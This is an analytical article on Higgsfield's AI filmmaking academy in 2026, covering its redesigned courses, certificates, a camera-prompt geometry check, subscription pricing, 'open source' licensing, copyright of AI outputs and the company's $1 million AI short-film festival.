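Higgsfield lists the redesign in its log just before film festival submissions opened on 10 August, so it probably happened in early August, around when the company published the "Hell Grind" files. The course that La Prensa Libre presented as the academy's flagship on 20 July was gone about three weeks later.

The new courses resemble YouTube guides split into short sections. The prompts that pop up during a video also stay in a side panel, and a written summary appears under the player. Higgsfield's *Learn. Create. Ship. All in one place*, the front page of the new academy, promises a quiz and a practical task after every section but mentions no pass mark.

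The table combines La Prensa Libre's figures for July with Higgsfield's own for the later courses.

| Course | Version of the academy | Level | Lessons | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting Started with Cinema Studio | July | Beginner | 12 | 27 |
| The AI Filmmaking Pipeline | July | Intermediate | 22 | 58 |
| Blockbuster 4K: The AI Filmmaking Pipeline | Redesigned | Intermediate | 10 | 40 |
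| Build an Ultra-Realistic Short Film in 4K | Redesigned | Intermediate | 19 | 33 |
| Make an AI Animated Short | Redesigned | Intermediate | 11 | 17 |
| Add AI VFX to Real Footage | Redesigned | Advanced | 11 | 12 |
| AI Creation: First Steps | Added in October | Beginner | 7 and an introduction | 102 |

The four film courses in the redesigned academy together last 102 minutes, as long as the beginners' course. One of the film courses reuses the title of the retired July course, so the two are easy to confuse.

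That course, Higgsfield's *Blockbuster 4K*, follows the making of a short adventure film rather than "Hell Grind". Students first watch the film, then take one lesson each on writing the script with Claude, building the assets, and generating scenes with a skill that writes the prompts. Most of the remaining lessons go through the film scene by scene, from a talking parrot and a sea battle to a desert chase and a jungle. The work follows much the same order as on "Hell Grind".

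Adilet Abish, whom Российская газета named as one of the directors of "Hell Grind", teaches *Build an Ultra-Realistic Short Film in 4K*. He turns a football story into script beats and a shot plan, then covers references, camera movement, performance and dialogue. Students also learn to select and assemble the shots, which is hard to learn from prompts alone.

Rus Syzdykov teaches the other two. In *Make an AI Animated Short*, he takes one story through eight visual styles, including manga and clay. This changes the usual consistency problem, because the audience has to recognise the story while the film's look keeps changing.

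In Syzdykov's *Add AI VFX to Real Footage*, students take a clip they have filmed on an ordinary camera and use Seedance 2.0 to replace the surroundings or add a creature, while keeping the person's face, the movement and the camera work.

Higgsfield's *Sauropods in the rain*, a lesson apparently from this course, shows how the academy explains a prompt. The student supplies a handheld clip of a man turning and reacting to something, and the prompt adds three long-necked dinosaurs in a rainy forest. It gives them the same overcast light and blue-green colour as the footage and keeps them partly hidden by mist and tree trunks. One lowers its head into the frame between two and three seconds in, just as the man looks back.

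According to the lesson, computer-generated creatures often look clean and weightless, so the mist is there to hide their outlines, and the slow neck movements and heavy footsteps make them seem large. A student could apply the same reasoning to a dragon. The timing resembles the training-room timetable in "Hell Grind", except that here a real actor has already set when things happen.

The course fits eleven lessons into twelve minutes, little more than a minute each. That is enough time to show a prompt, explain it and play the result, but not to show many failed attempts or how to choose among them. The level "advanced" seems to refer to the difficulty of the effects, because the course is too short to cover them in much depth.

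### The October course and the certificates

Higgsfield added "AI Creation: First Steps" in mid-October. According to its log, the seven lessons and an introduction last 1 hour 42 minutes, slightly longer than advertised on the sales page. The course now uses the web address that previously belonged to the July introduction to Cinema Studio.

Each lesson comes with a PDF guide. Higgsfield's three examples of homework are a video, a product photo and a video advertisement. Two are marketing tasks, which suits the platform because marketers accounted for most of its use in January. Someone who wants to make films would probably need one of the intermediate courses afterwards.

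For homework, students submit their own generations from the previous three days, a limit that stops them from handing in older work. Completing the required tasks unlocks the next lesson. Nobody grades the tasks, and students don't have to show that they followed the lesson well. The homework requires a subscription.

Students earned the July certificate by scoring at least 80 per cent in the tests, completing tasks that the software checked, and making a scene. The October certificate requires them to go through the lessons and submit recent work. Higgsfield describes public verification only for the July certificate. The sales page suggests that students share the October one themselves: "post it in your stories".

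Neither certificate shows that the holder can make a good film. Higgsfield does not mention a teacher judging the final scene in July, and it says it does not grade the October homework. An employer would learn more from watching the scene than from either certificate.

TheWrap reported in August that users could become "certified" for free. That fits the July course, which came with free generations, better than the October one. Higgsfield's outlines of the four film courses don't mention a certificate.

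### Learning to recognise AI slop

Adil Alimzhanov, Higgsfield's content lead and YouTube host, told TheWrap that users should first learn to identify "AI slop", a dismissive term for AI pictures and films that look artificial or careless. The signs he described were skin that is too smooth, lighting that is too perfect and faces that are too symmetrical. He said viewers may sense that something is wrong even if they can't say what, and this takes them out of the story.

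The filmmaker therefore has to be able to name the fault, because "it looks fake" gives no clue about what to change. The July course had a lesson on this, Higgsfield's *Spot the slop*, which deals mainly with pictures of places. It teaches four signs:

- Shadows drop straight to flat black instead of darkening gradually.
- Objects such as crates and railings look plausible at a glance but make no sense up close.
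- An effect appears in only part of the picture, such as rain in one corner.
- Surfaces look oily or soapy, so a viewer can't tell what they are made of.

These faults matter more in a film than in a single picture because the filmmaker uses the picture as a reference for video. According to the lesson, black patches spread to every character added to the scene, half-formed objects turn to mush and multiply, and reflections crawl across oily surfaces. Higgsfield tells students to test a picture in Seedance only if they see no fault in it but need to see it move to settle a doubt.

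The lesson also compares two image models on the same description of a farmhouse and describes their typical faults. Pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro look symmetrical, evenly lit and staged, like stock photography. The model also exaggerates edits, so a request for graffiti on one wall can result in graffiti all over the location. Pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 are too sharp, too yellow and in focus everywhere. In the lesson's example of a garage, the same texture covers the cabinets and the cars.

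Higgsfield gives no similar description of Soul Cinema, its own image model, though both pictures in the exercise come from it and each has four faults for the student to find. Higgsfield was honest in choosing these pictures, but describing the model's tendencies would have helped students who were about to use it for most of their characters.

In the exercise, students click on a suspected fault, and a marker appears only if the click is close enough. Higgsfield also asks them to predict how each fault would affect a later shot. The predictions probably teach more than the clicking, because they help students decide which faults need fixing.

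Unlike filmmakers, students know there are exactly four faults, so the exercise is easier than real work in that respect. Someone who has learned always to find four might also reject a good picture. A separate practice game deals with this better because, according to La Prensa Libre, players swipe through images to separate slop from clean work. Higgsfield says the game has timed rounds and no repeated pictures.

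Students can't learn to recognise every fault from still pictures. Reviewers of "Hell Grind" complained of a jittering frame rate, weightless fights and children laughing in unison, none of which a viewer could see in a single frame. The redesigned academy's course "How to evaluate AI filmmaking demos" covers subjects closer to what these reviewers noticed. Its eleven lessons include camera motion, faces under strain, fight choreography and the layout of a scene. The last lesson, *Name the trade-off*, appears to have students judge what a demo does well and badly.

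Alimzhanov also said Higgsfield tries to build a natural look into its generations. A request as short as "girl standing in a park" can produce film grain, skin texture and a deliberate camera angle. This could help beginners avoid the plastic look he described, but they would still have to notice errors such as rain that falls in only one corner.

### A dolly zoom from the prompt bank

The academy's front page also offers a prompt bank with 46 examples in its camera category. Each describes a movement, such as a crane shot or a drone circling the subject, and has a button for trying it.

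Many of the prompts have as many words about what the camera must not do as about what it should do. The prompt for a pan to the right, in which the camera turns on the spot, rules out seven other movements. *CINEDANCE V4* advises against long lists of prohibitions, but Higgsfield gives a reason for them here. A dolly, in which the camera itself moves, and a zoom, in which only the lens changes, sound alike in ordinary language, so the same prompt can produce a smooth approach on one run and an abrupt zoom on the next.

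The mix-up is easy to make. In its guide to camera prompts, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, correctly defines a zoom as a change in the lens's focal length, but lists "Camera moves forward" as a way to request one.

A dolly zoom combines both movements. The camera approaches a person while the lens widens, so the person stays the same size in the picture and the background seems to retreat. Alfred Hitchcock made the effect famous in "Vertigo". In the academy's prompt, the camera moves from 6 metres to 2.5 metres while the field of view widens from 18 to 84 degrees, and the head stays "EXACTLY constant in frame".

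A real camera could not follow all of these instructions. At distance d, a lens with an angle of view θ takes in a width of:

w = 2d tan(θ / 2)

The start and end of the shot therefore give:

- **Start:** 2 × 6 × tan 9° = 1.9 metres
- **End:** 2 × 2.5 × tan 42° = 4.5 metres

The picture would take in more than twice as much at the end, so the head would shrink to about 42 per cent of its original size. In a video 1,920 pixels wide, a head 16 centimetres across would go from about 160 pixels to fewer than 70. (This treats the field of view as the angle from left to right. If it is the angle from corner to corner, the pixel counts change but the head shrinks by the same proportion.)

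The head stays the same size in the frame if the distance multiplied by tan(θ / 2) stays the same, where θ is the angle of view. At 2.5 metres that requires an angle of about 42 degrees, half the 84 degrees in the prompt. The user could instead keep the 84 degrees and move the camera to about 1.1 metres from the subject.

Even if the figures for the start and end of the shot were right, a camera moving steadily would need a lens that widened at an uneven rate. Halfway along, at 4.25 metres, the correct angle is about 25 degrees, but a lens widening steadily from 18 to 42 degrees would already be at 30. The head would look about 16 per cent too small before growing back. The prompt requires the two movements to be "perfectly synchronized" but includes no method for doing this.

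A 3D program such as Blender would apply these figures exactly, and the user would see the head shrink. A video model receives them as text, along with the statements that the head stays constant and the background stretches away, and generates a clip to fit the whole description. It may well produce a convincing dolly zoom despite the contradiction, because those statements describe the desired result clearly.

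The prompt is therefore more like a note to a camera operator than a set of camera settings. Higgsfield puts the figures in square brackets so users can change them, and replacing 84 with 42 would remove the contradiction. But some changes may have no measurable effect. Starting the camera at 8 metres instead of 6, for example, might produce much the same clip.

A user could test this by generating several clips with each figure and measuring the head in the first and last frames. The academy gives no success rates for its prompts, so it is unclear whether the figures improve the shot. AWS suggests only "Dolly zoom" or "Vertigo shot", though for a different model.

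Google Cloud's *Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform video generation prompt guide* warns that Google does not officially support some advanced camera angles and that their reliability can vary. In Cinema Studio, users choose some camera properties from a menu instead of describing them in the prompt, such as an aperture of f/1.4, f/4 or f/11. The menu makes a choice easier to repeat, but the model still has no physical aperture.

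### How other courses compare

Curious Refuge, an online school for AI filmmaking, charges $749 for an introductory course. Curious Refuge's *THE FUTURE OF FILMMAKING IS HERE* describes four weeks of video lessons that students can watch at any time, with weekly homework, a completion certificate and twelve months of access. The course also covers distribution and publicity, which the outlines of Higgsfield's film courses don't mention.

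The biggest difference is that professional artists comment on homework at Curious Refuge, so a student whose dialogue scene doesn't work can find out why. Higgsfield's software can only confirm that a task is complete, though the company directs students to its Discord community, where other users may help. Curious Refuge also recommends Adobe's editing software, so its fee does not cover everything a student may need.

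AINVFX's *Generative AI Bootcamp for Film and TV* is even more intensive, with two instructors, twelve places and 60 hours of teaching. Students work on their own projects, and a jury of working professionals reviews them halfway through the course and again in the last session.

HeyGen's academy is more like Higgsfield's, because HeyGen also sells AI video software, but it teaches general video-making rather than filmmaking. HeyGen (2024) describes a self-paced foundation course followed by a 45-question exam. The pass mark is 80 per cent, as in Higgsfield's July tests, and students can retake the exam. The course therefore requires more proof of knowledge than Higgsfield's October course, but a student can pass such an exam without having made a watchable video.

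## What is free, what costs money and who may reuse the files

Higgsfield Academy's lessons are free, which makes them a bargain beside a $749 course for people who only want to watch. Copying the prompts shown in the lessons and reading the "Hell Grind" files are also free. According to Higgsfield, people without a subscription can generate with a small set of models, but they receive no credits.

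Students on the beginners' course need an active subscription and credits to complete the required homework and unlock later lessons, Higgsfield explains in the answers at the bottom of the course's sales page. Elsewhere on the page, it promises that there is "Nothing to buy". It also says in the answers that anyone can watch all the lessons for free, which seems to conflict with locking the later ones. Perhaps the lock applies only to a student's progress through the course. The certificate has no separate price, but students must complete the course to get it, so they have to pay for the subscription and credits that the homework requires.

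The cheapest way to do that is probably to buy one month of the Starter plan. *Higgsfield Pricing 2026* (Ramonov, 2026) lists it at $19 for 270 credits, enough for about fifteen clips from Seedance 2.0 Fast, a cut-down version of the model. That should cover a few small tasks. But the teachers choose the model for each lesson, and a student who needs the full Seedance 2.0 or 2.5 has to buy the Plus plan.

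### What the plans cost

The table gives monthly prices in October 2026. The Starter figures come from Ramonov and the others from Higgsfield's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* (2026).

| Plan | Price per month | Credits | Price per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $19 | 270 | 7.0 cents |
| Plus | $49 | 1,000 | 4.9 cents |
| Ultra, smallest size | $129 | 3,000 | 4.3 cents |
| Ultra, middle size | $220 | 6,000 | 3.7 cents |
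| Ultra, largest size | $310 | 9,000 | 3.4 cents |

In June, Higgsfield (2026) said it adjusted plans and prices to the customer's country, so not everyone sees these prices. It put individual plans at $9 to $375 a month. On 30 October, Ramonov found Plus at $59 for 1,200 credits, which differs from the figures Higgsfield had checked ten days earlier but works out to almost the same price per credit. Annual billing lowers the monthly price. Under terms that took effect on 27 August, Higgsfield (2026) promises at least 30 days' notice before it raises a subscription price.

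The $400,000 that Higgsfield reported for computing on "Hell Grind" looks more like the retail value of the crew's credits than what Higgsfield paid its suppliers. The crew planned to use 10 million credits, which would cost a customer between $344,000 and $490,000 at the Plus and Ultra rates. This comparison assumes that the crew used all 10 million and that prices in the spring were similar to those on the price list.

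Higgsfield's estimates of how many videos a plan buys are less helpful. Ramonov reports that the pricing page equates 1,200 credits with about 80 Seedance 2.5 videos, or 15 credits each, but doesn't give their length or resolution. At Higgsfield's rates, an eight-second clip takes 24 credits at 480p, the lowest resolution, and 128 at 1080p. Fifteen credits would therefore buy about five seconds at 480p, and the full 1,200 would buy nine eight-second clips at 1080p.

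### A one-minute film

The cost of a film depends mostly on how often the filmmaker has to try again. Suppose a one-minute film has ten shots of six seconds each, about the average length in the opening of "Hell Grind", and the filmmaker generates an eight-second clip for every attempt. At the Plus rate, with Seedance 2.5, the bill would be:

| Attempts per shot | Generations | Every attempt at 1080p | Attempts at 480p, then ten final clips at 1080p |
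|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3,840 credits, $188 | 2,000 credits, $98 |
| 15 | 150 | 19,200 credits, $941 | 4,880 credits, $239 |
| 64 | 640 | 81,920 credits, $4,014 | 16,640 credits, $815 |

Higgsfield uses three attempts in its worked example. The "Hell Grind" crew would stop and simplify a shot at fifteen attempts, and the film's opening averaged 64. A simple scene might need fewer than fifteen, but getting it in three attempts would take a lot of luck.

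A subscriber can't buy exactly the number of credits in the table. The cheapest version needs 2,000 credits, which means two months of Plus or one month of Ultra at $129. Subscription credits expire each month, so somebody who finishes early loses the remainder. Still pictures add little to the total. An image from Nano Banana Pro takes two credits by Ramonov's figures, so fifty character and location pictures would cost about $5.

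The right-hand column works best with Seedance 2.5's Draft Mode, which reuses the chosen draft's seed for the final render. Customers in the United States can't use that mode, so if they draft at 480p and then generate at 1080p, they may get a different clip with new faults.

An unlimited pass removes the charge for each attempt, but Higgsfield's advice on when to buy one is misleading. It tells customers to calculate how many clips they must make to break even by dividing the price of the pass by $6.27, the cost of an eight-second 1080p clip on Plus. But the unlimited Seedance 2.5 offer it describes, on the Scale business plan, only covers clips up to 720p, and an eight-second clip at that resolution costs $2.74. A customer would need to make more than twice as many clips as Higgsfield suggests before that pass saved any money.

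#### Whether other sellers are cheaper

Higgsfield compared five AI video platforms and found that it was the cheapest for Seedance 2.5 at 1080p. A clip cost $6.27 on Higgsfield, $6.93 on ByteDance's own service, Dreamina, and $13.06 on Runway. The comparison used each platform's cheapest plan that includes the model, which favoured Higgsfield because its entry plan costs $49 and the others cost $14 to $20. On more expensive plans, Runway's price falls to $5.44 a clip, compared with $5.50 on Higgsfield's Ultra plan.

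The crew wrote the "Hell Grind" prompts for the older model, Seedance 2.0, so its price matters more to somebody who wants to try them. On that model, Dreamina charges $3.12 for the same length and resolution, a third less than Higgsfield's $4.70.

Ramonov, whose company sells a service for publishing finished videos, also considered buying from KIE.ai, which resells Seedance by the second without a subscription. She concluded that it cost about twice as much as Higgsfield even at the lowest resolution. But she relied on the estimate of 80 videos. For clips of equal length and quality, the two are almost level:

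| Eight seconds of Seedance 2.5 | Higgsfield Plus, billed monthly | KIE.ai |
|---|---|---|
| 480p | $1.18 | $1.12 |
| 720p | $2.74 | $2.52 |
| 1080p | $6.27 | $6.32 |

Higgsfield costs about a fifth less with annual billing than with monthly billing. The discount is worthwhile for somebody who makes videos every month, but a filmmaker who works in bursts would do better to pay by the second.

### What "open source" means here

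In its funding announcement of 17 August, Higgsfield (2026) said it had "open sourced" its main films, including "Hell Grind" and a second feature, "The Cully Hill Boys". The term comes from software. The definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, requires a licence to let anyone use the source code for any purpose, change it and pass it on, including in a product they sell. The permission can't depend on using one company's product.

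Higgsfield's announcement offers "complete access to the underlying project files within Higgsfield's workspace". People can view all the files, but viewing them does not in itself give anyone a licence to reuse them.

The most detailed licence covers other people's films. In the rules for its film festival, Higgsfield (2026) offered entrants an "Open-Source Mode", which published their prompts and generations as they worked. An entrant who switched it on gave every registered user the right to copy and adapt the prompts, free of charge and without naming the author. The conditions were much tighter than those of open-source software:

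- Users may run the prompts only on higgsfield.ai, not on another platform or on their own computers.
- They may not sell the prompts as a separate product.
- The author can withdraw the permission for any prompt that nobody has yet reused.
- The permission does not include the generated pictures, clips and sounds, which stay with the author.

The last condition matters most to a filmmaker, because the "Hell Grind" method uses a generated character sheet to keep the hero's face the same. Other people may copy the prompt that produced the sheet but may not reuse the sheet, and the same prompt will probably generate a different face.

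Higgsfield also made every eligible festival project public after the deadline, with its prompts and assets, whether or not the entrant had chosen Open-Source Mode. For projects not in that mode, the rules let people view them but grant no licence to reuse them. For shared projects in its chat feature, however, Higgsfield says people can recreate collaborators' generations or use them as references.

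The clearest permission to reuse "Hell Grind" is also in the festival rules, which let entrants freely use official Higgsfield material "such as HellGrind". This apparently covered the pictures as well as the prompts. But entrants had to generate their AI images and video on Higgsfield, so the rule is not a general licence to use the film's monsters on another platform. It would be safer to ask Higgsfield before doing that.

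The models are also closed. Someone with the complete files of "Hell Grind" still needs Seedance 2.0, Soul Cinema and the image models from Google and OpenAI, and can't download any of them, whereas a programmer can usually build an open-source program with free tools. Higgsfield offers a few models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that one writes text. Higgsfield's users also depend on where each supplier chooses to sell, as American customers found with Draft Mode.

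The name Higgsfield uses on its community page, "open project", is a better description. The release is still unusually generous for a film, since studios rarely let the public see all their rejected takes. Students can learn from these takes without a licence.

### Whether a copied prompt works elsewhere

Mahi de Silva told TheWrap that people could paste a prompt from Higgsfield into another system but were likely to lose "the visual coherence, the visual fidelity from scene to scene". TheWrap paraphrased him more strongly, writing that users could only really get consistency on Higgsfield's own platform.

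De Silva's claim is probably right about the text alone. On another platform, a name such as @roco_wet no longer calls up any pictures, and the written description of Roco isn't enough to determine what his face looks like.

Some instructions may also be set outside the prompt. According to Higgsfield, Cinema Studio 3.5 let users choose the genre, colours, camera, lens and light once for a whole project, and applied those settings to every shot. Someone who copies only the prompt text does not get those settings.

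Higgsfield may also change the wording of prompts. If Cinema Studio expands requests in the way OpenAI described in January, the prompt on the project page differs slightly from the one Seedance used. This is less likely to matter for "Hell Grind", whose prompts already run to thousands of characters and leave little to add.

A careful user can still move a shot to another platform. Dreamina, Runway and the other platforms in Higgsfield's price comparison also run Seedance 2.0, and the model accepts reference images on all of them. A user could save the pictures (with permission), upload them, replace the @ names and write the project's camera and lighting into the prompt, which would give the model nearly the same input. The result would differ from the crew's clip, as would the result of a second run on Higgsfield.

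Someone could easily test the claim by running one shot twenty times on each platform, with the same model, pictures and settings, and counting how often Roco still looks like Roco. De Silva gave TheWrap no such figures. Without them, his explanation is convincing when someone only pastes in a prompt, but doubtful when they have the complete set of files.

He also has an interest in saying so. Publishing the prompts could have helped competitors who sell the same model for less, and customers who believe the prompts work only on Higgsfield have no reason to compare prices. The festival licence also gives reason to doubt his claim, because Higgsfield would have had little need to forbid people to use the prompts elsewhere if they really lost their value there.

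Higgsfield does save its customers work. Its saved characters, shared folders and automatic references are useful on a film with hundreds of shots, and a filmmaker might reasonably pay extra for them.

### What Higgsfield gains

De Silva said the academy and the published files were meant to teach. He told TheWrap that the company wanted filmmakers to apply what they already knew about cameras, lenses and set design, and that it celebrated creators by letting them realise their ideas "at a tiny fraction of what it used to cost". As the business reason, he said in the same interview that Higgsfield is "in the tools distribution business" and that studios would get mixed signals if they thought it meant to compete with them.

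The two purposes fit together because anyone who tries a prompt on Higgsfield spends credits. The published files also support de Silva's assurance to the studios, although Higgsfield has made two feature films and runs a streaming section for its own series.

On the day TheWrap published the interview, Higgsfield announced that it had raised $400 million in a round led by the investment firm DST Global. It planned to spend the money on research, infrastructure, hiring and sales. The academy appears near the end of the announcement as one of two efforts to address a "widening skills gap". The other, Higgsfield For Good, offers AI tools to schools and charities.

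TheWrap's interview gave annualised revenue of more than $500 million and 26 million users, while Higgsfield's announcement gave $700 million and more than 30 million users. TheWrap may have used older figures. The announcement also names Mashrabov, not de Silva, as chief executive, and is the better source on that point.

Higgsfield told investors and the press that the academy's interactive courses had attracted more than 400,000 visitors, who had completed 67,000 lessons. At most 67,000 visitors therefore completed a lesson, and about five in six or more completed none. Many people look at free courses and leave, so the visitor count is a poor measure of how many people learned anything.

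The academy cannot bring in much money directly either. If one visitor in ten had bought a month of Plus at October's price, Higgsfield would have earned about $2 million, roughly a day's revenue for a company that takes in $700 million a year. The larger gains are probably indirect. Customers who have built their characters in Cinema Studio are less likely to leave, and a training programme makes a company with a history of misleading marketing look more serious to studios and investors.

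Although that motive doesn't make the lessons worse, it helps explain why the academy teaches people to use Higgsfield but gives them little help deciding whether they need it.

### Who owns a prompt or a clip

Higgsfield tells customers "You own your outputs" in *Who owns my generations, and can I use them commercially?*. The company claims no ownership of their prompts, pictures or videos, and lets them sell the results without buying another licence. This settles the matter between Higgsfield and the customer, but it can't give the customer a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

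American copyright law protects only what a human being has created. In a January 2025 report on AI, the US Copyright Office concluded that with the technology then available, prompts alone, however detailed, did not give a person enough control over the result to be its author. Neither repeated attempts nor choosing the best result changed this. The crew's 64 attempts at a shot would therefore not give them authorship of the one they kept.

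The Office did leave room for human work that remains visible in the result. A person can have copyright in a drawing that the model altered, in their own changes to a generated picture, or in the way they selected and arranged the material. For a film like "Hell Grind", that probably means:

- **The script:** Protected where people wrote it, but not where Claude did.
- **A single clip made from text:** Probably unprotected.
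- **The edited film:** Protected as an arrangement of clips, which would stop somebody from copying the whole film but perhaps not from taking one shot.
- **A prompt:** Protected as a piece of writing if a person wrote it and it is creative enough. Many of these prompts may fail that test, because the method has Claude write the full text from a person's short description.

Nobody can own the methods, so anyone may crop the head out of a full-length picture or describe a room from one side of a line. The prompts have weak protection, but a person who accepts Higgsfield's rules when opening an account may still be bound by them under contract.

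Later rulings have supported the rule that a work must have a human author, but they have not settled how much prompting might be enough. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who named his machine as the sole author of a picture. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. A director who plans, prompts and edits has a much better case than Thaler did.

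#### What Higgsfield may do with customers' work

Higgsfield takes a licence to store and process customers' work while it is on the platform. It may also train its models on that work, unless the customer has an Enterprise agreement. Deleting the work stops future training but doesn't change models already trained on it. The terms forbid customers to train any AI model on what they generate with Higgsfield's models, whereas open source allows every use.

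According to MindStudio, Higgsfield used to claim a perpetual, irrevocable licence to customers' outputs, which it could pass on to others, but has since deleted that clause from these terms. Festival entrants still granted it a perpetual licence to show their films, in whole or in part, in its advertising.

Customers are also responsible if their work infringes someone else's rights. Higgsfield offers protection against such claims only on its Enterprise plan, so a student who sells a short film made with Seedance carries the risk alone.

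A court case may show how large that risk is. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025 over pictures of characters such as Batman. One issue is whether the company or the user who typed the prompt makes the copy, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. Midjourney is likely to argue that its users do. If a court agrees, users could be liable for what they generate.

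Warner Bros. also objected to Midjourney's page of users' pictures, arguing that it encouraged more infringement. Higgsfield has a similar page and publishes prompts as well, which would make a copyrighted character even easier to copy.

### The faces in "The Cully Hill Boys"

Higgsfield's second feature raises the problem of permission to use real people's likenesses, which "Hell Grind" mostly avoids. TheWrap describes "The Cully Hill Boys" as a comic action film with the likenesses of the former UFC champion Israel Adesanya, the mixed martial arts fighter Quinton "Rampage" Jackson and the livestreamer N3on. The article doesn't report what they agreed to or whether Higgsfield paid them.

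Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. If Adesanya gave Higgsfield permission to put him in one film, that permission would not automatically cover a stranger who uses the project's reference pictures to put him in an advertisement. Higgsfield's terms also forbid customers to use another person's image without that person's consent.

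Higgsfield's festival rules were stricter still and barred entrants from depicting any identifiable real person, including themselves, even with consent. A film like "The Cully Hill Boys" would therefore have been ineligible.

The rule also complicates the permission to use "Hell Grind". The temple and the demons were safer choices for entrants than the hero, Roco, because Higgsfield had modelled him on one of its employees, and using him might have meant showing an identifiable person.

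## The film contest and the public response, August to December 2026

Higgsfield reported 67,000 completed lessons in mid-August, about one for every six visitors to the academy's courses. That summer's film courses had at least ten lessons each, so if all the completed lessons came from courses like these, at most 6,700 people had finished one. The real number is probably much lower, since many people stop after a lesson or two. Higgsfield gave no newer figure in its product log when it added the October course.

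Far more people seem to have learned by making something. On 10 August the company opened the Higgsfield Global Film Festival, an online contest for AI short films with $1 million in prizes. It had already published three of its own projects as reference material. "Hell Grind" was almost certainly one of them, because its files went online about four days before the contest opened and the festival rules name it as material entrants may use. TheWrap presented the release as part of the academy, but it was also preparation for the contest.

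### What entrants had to do

The winner would receive $500,000, second place $200,000 and third place $100,000. The audience's favourite would also receive $100,000, and ten honourable mentions would receive $10,000 each. Films had to last at least three minutes, and teams could have up to four members.

Entrants had to generate all AI pictures and video inside a special project in Cinema Studio. They could also use ordinary software such as Blender, Photoshop and DaVinci Resolve, as the "Hell Grind" crew probably did. Higgsfield required AI tools for all music, voices and sound effects, though, so entrants couldn't use their own recordings of music or dialogue. The company also wanted to use the films in its advertising, and this rule probably spared it disputes over music rights and performers' consent. But the rule excluded anyone who wanted to combine real performances with generated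 pictures, which is how Chuck Russell plans to work.

Every entrant also had to post the finished film, with Higgsfield's watermark, publicly on Instagram, YouTube, X or Reddit. The jury ignored the post's view count, but deleting the post could disqualify the film.

The deadline moved at least once. Higgsfield first announced 3 September, which gave people 24 days. Its log later listed 14 September, but the official rules give 16 September, the day the company last updated them. The rules are the better source because they override anything else on the site. They still describe the period for generating material as "approximately 24 days", although it had grown to 37. Higgsfield also moved the results from the first week of October to the last, to allow more time to review entries.

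#### Whether entry was free

Lang (2026) reported on 5 August, in *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition*, that entrants had to be Higgsfield subscribers. The rules that took effect five days later let any registered adult enter and win without a paid plan, and Higgsfield repeated this on the festival page. Lang may have relied on an earlier version of the terms or made a mistake.

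Entry was free, but people without a subscription receive no credits. A three-minute film needs about 30 shots of six seconds each. Generating them with Seedance 2.5, at fifteen attempts per shot and with the drafts at the lowest resolution, would cost around $700 at October's prices.

Higgsfield could give a project up to 100,000 credits, enough to cover that many times over. Candidates didn't have to apply, but they had to publish an unfinished version of the film first. Someone without credits would have had trouble making the scene they needed to be considered. According to Higgsfield's *Global Film Festival*, the credits expired on 14 September, two days before the final deadline.

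### From 67,223 entries to 14 prizes

The contest drew 67,223 entries from 176 countries, according to an article about a Hungarian finalist, *67 ezer nevezésből jutott döntőbe egy magyar AI-film egy nemzetközi filmfesztiválon* (Tóth, 2026). The similarity to the 67,000 completed lessons is a coincidence. One person could enter any number of films, so there were probably fewer entrants than entries.

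Of these, 126 films reached the final, about one in 530. Up to 50 places went to the films that did best in a public ranking while their makers were still working on them. Higgsfield's creative team chose the rest, at least 76 films.

The jury had four members:

- Edwin Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar and former president of Disney's animation studio
- Phedon Papamichael, the cinematographer of "Ford v Ferrari"
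- Paul W. S. Anderson, who directed "Resident Evil"
- Alex Proyas, who directed "The Crow" and "I, Robot"

The jurors had six days to review the shortlist. At three to five minutes a film, it would take six to eleven hours to watch, so they could easily have seen all of it. They did not have to consider the other 99.8 per cent of entries. Higgsfield promoted the contest with the jurors' names, but its own staff and customers made nearly all of the decisions.

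The staff had a much harder job. If every entry met the three-minute minimum, watching them all once would take about 3,400 hours. Finishing in the three weeks set aside would require around twenty people watching eight hours a day without a day off. Higgsfield could have afforded this, but many films probably got only a quick look.

#### Who could vote

Entry was free, but only customers with an active paid plan could vote in the public ranking or, later, for the Audience Choice prize. The restriction had a legitimate use, because anyone rigging the vote would have to pay for every fake account, but it also gave entrants' friends a reason to subscribe.

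In the first round, Higgsfield scored each film on its votes for and against, followers and comments, and kept the weighting secret. It also hid the votes against, even from the film's maker. Entrants could ask their followers for support, so a filmmaker with a large audience had an advantage over a beginner with a better film.

The vote for the $100,000 prize restarted from zero and was fairer. Each customer had up to five votes and could give each film only one, after watching it to the end. But few people were likely to watch all 126 finalists, so fame would still have helped.

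#### Everyone's files

Higgsfield could check that a film's pictures came from its platform by looking at the history of generations in the entrant's project. The projects it made public after the deadline may be more useful to students than "Hell Grind", because a three-minute film by one or two people is closer to what a beginner would attempt, and there are thousands to compare. The good ones are hard to find, but the shortlist is a reasonable place to start.

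ContentGrip's *Higgsfield’s US$1M film festival turns creators into its next growth channel* describes the contest as both a prize programme and a way to acquire customers and content. This description fits, because Higgsfield received a public post with its watermark for every complete entry, while the prize money comes to about $15 per entry. That is less than the price of one month of the cheapest plan and less than a fifth of the roughly $80 that Higgsfield Earn had paid the average creator.

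### Whether beginners did well

Higgsfield revealed the winners in a YouTube premiere and listed them on the festival page. Its log entry on the results gives the prizes and criteria but not the winners' names, films or backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether any of them had started from the academy's lessons. Tóth discusses only one finalist, "ROAR", an AI short by Donát Sisák.

Tens of thousands of attempts at a short film were submitted, which would have been very unlikely a few years earlier. The number of entries is much weaker evidence of the academy's role. At most about 6,700 people had finished a course by the middle of August, a tenth of the number of entries a month later. Unless enrolment jumped in between, most entrants probably hadn't finished a course, though some will have copied prompts from a single lesson or used the files directly.

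Beginners also faced experienced competitors. Higgsfield barred its employees but allowed its creative partners and contractors to enter if they had no part in the judging. The jury's criteria were mostly traditional: directing and storytelling, visual craft, sound and editing, and originality. An experienced wedding video editor would start well ahead on at least two of these, while the published prompts help mainly with visual craft.

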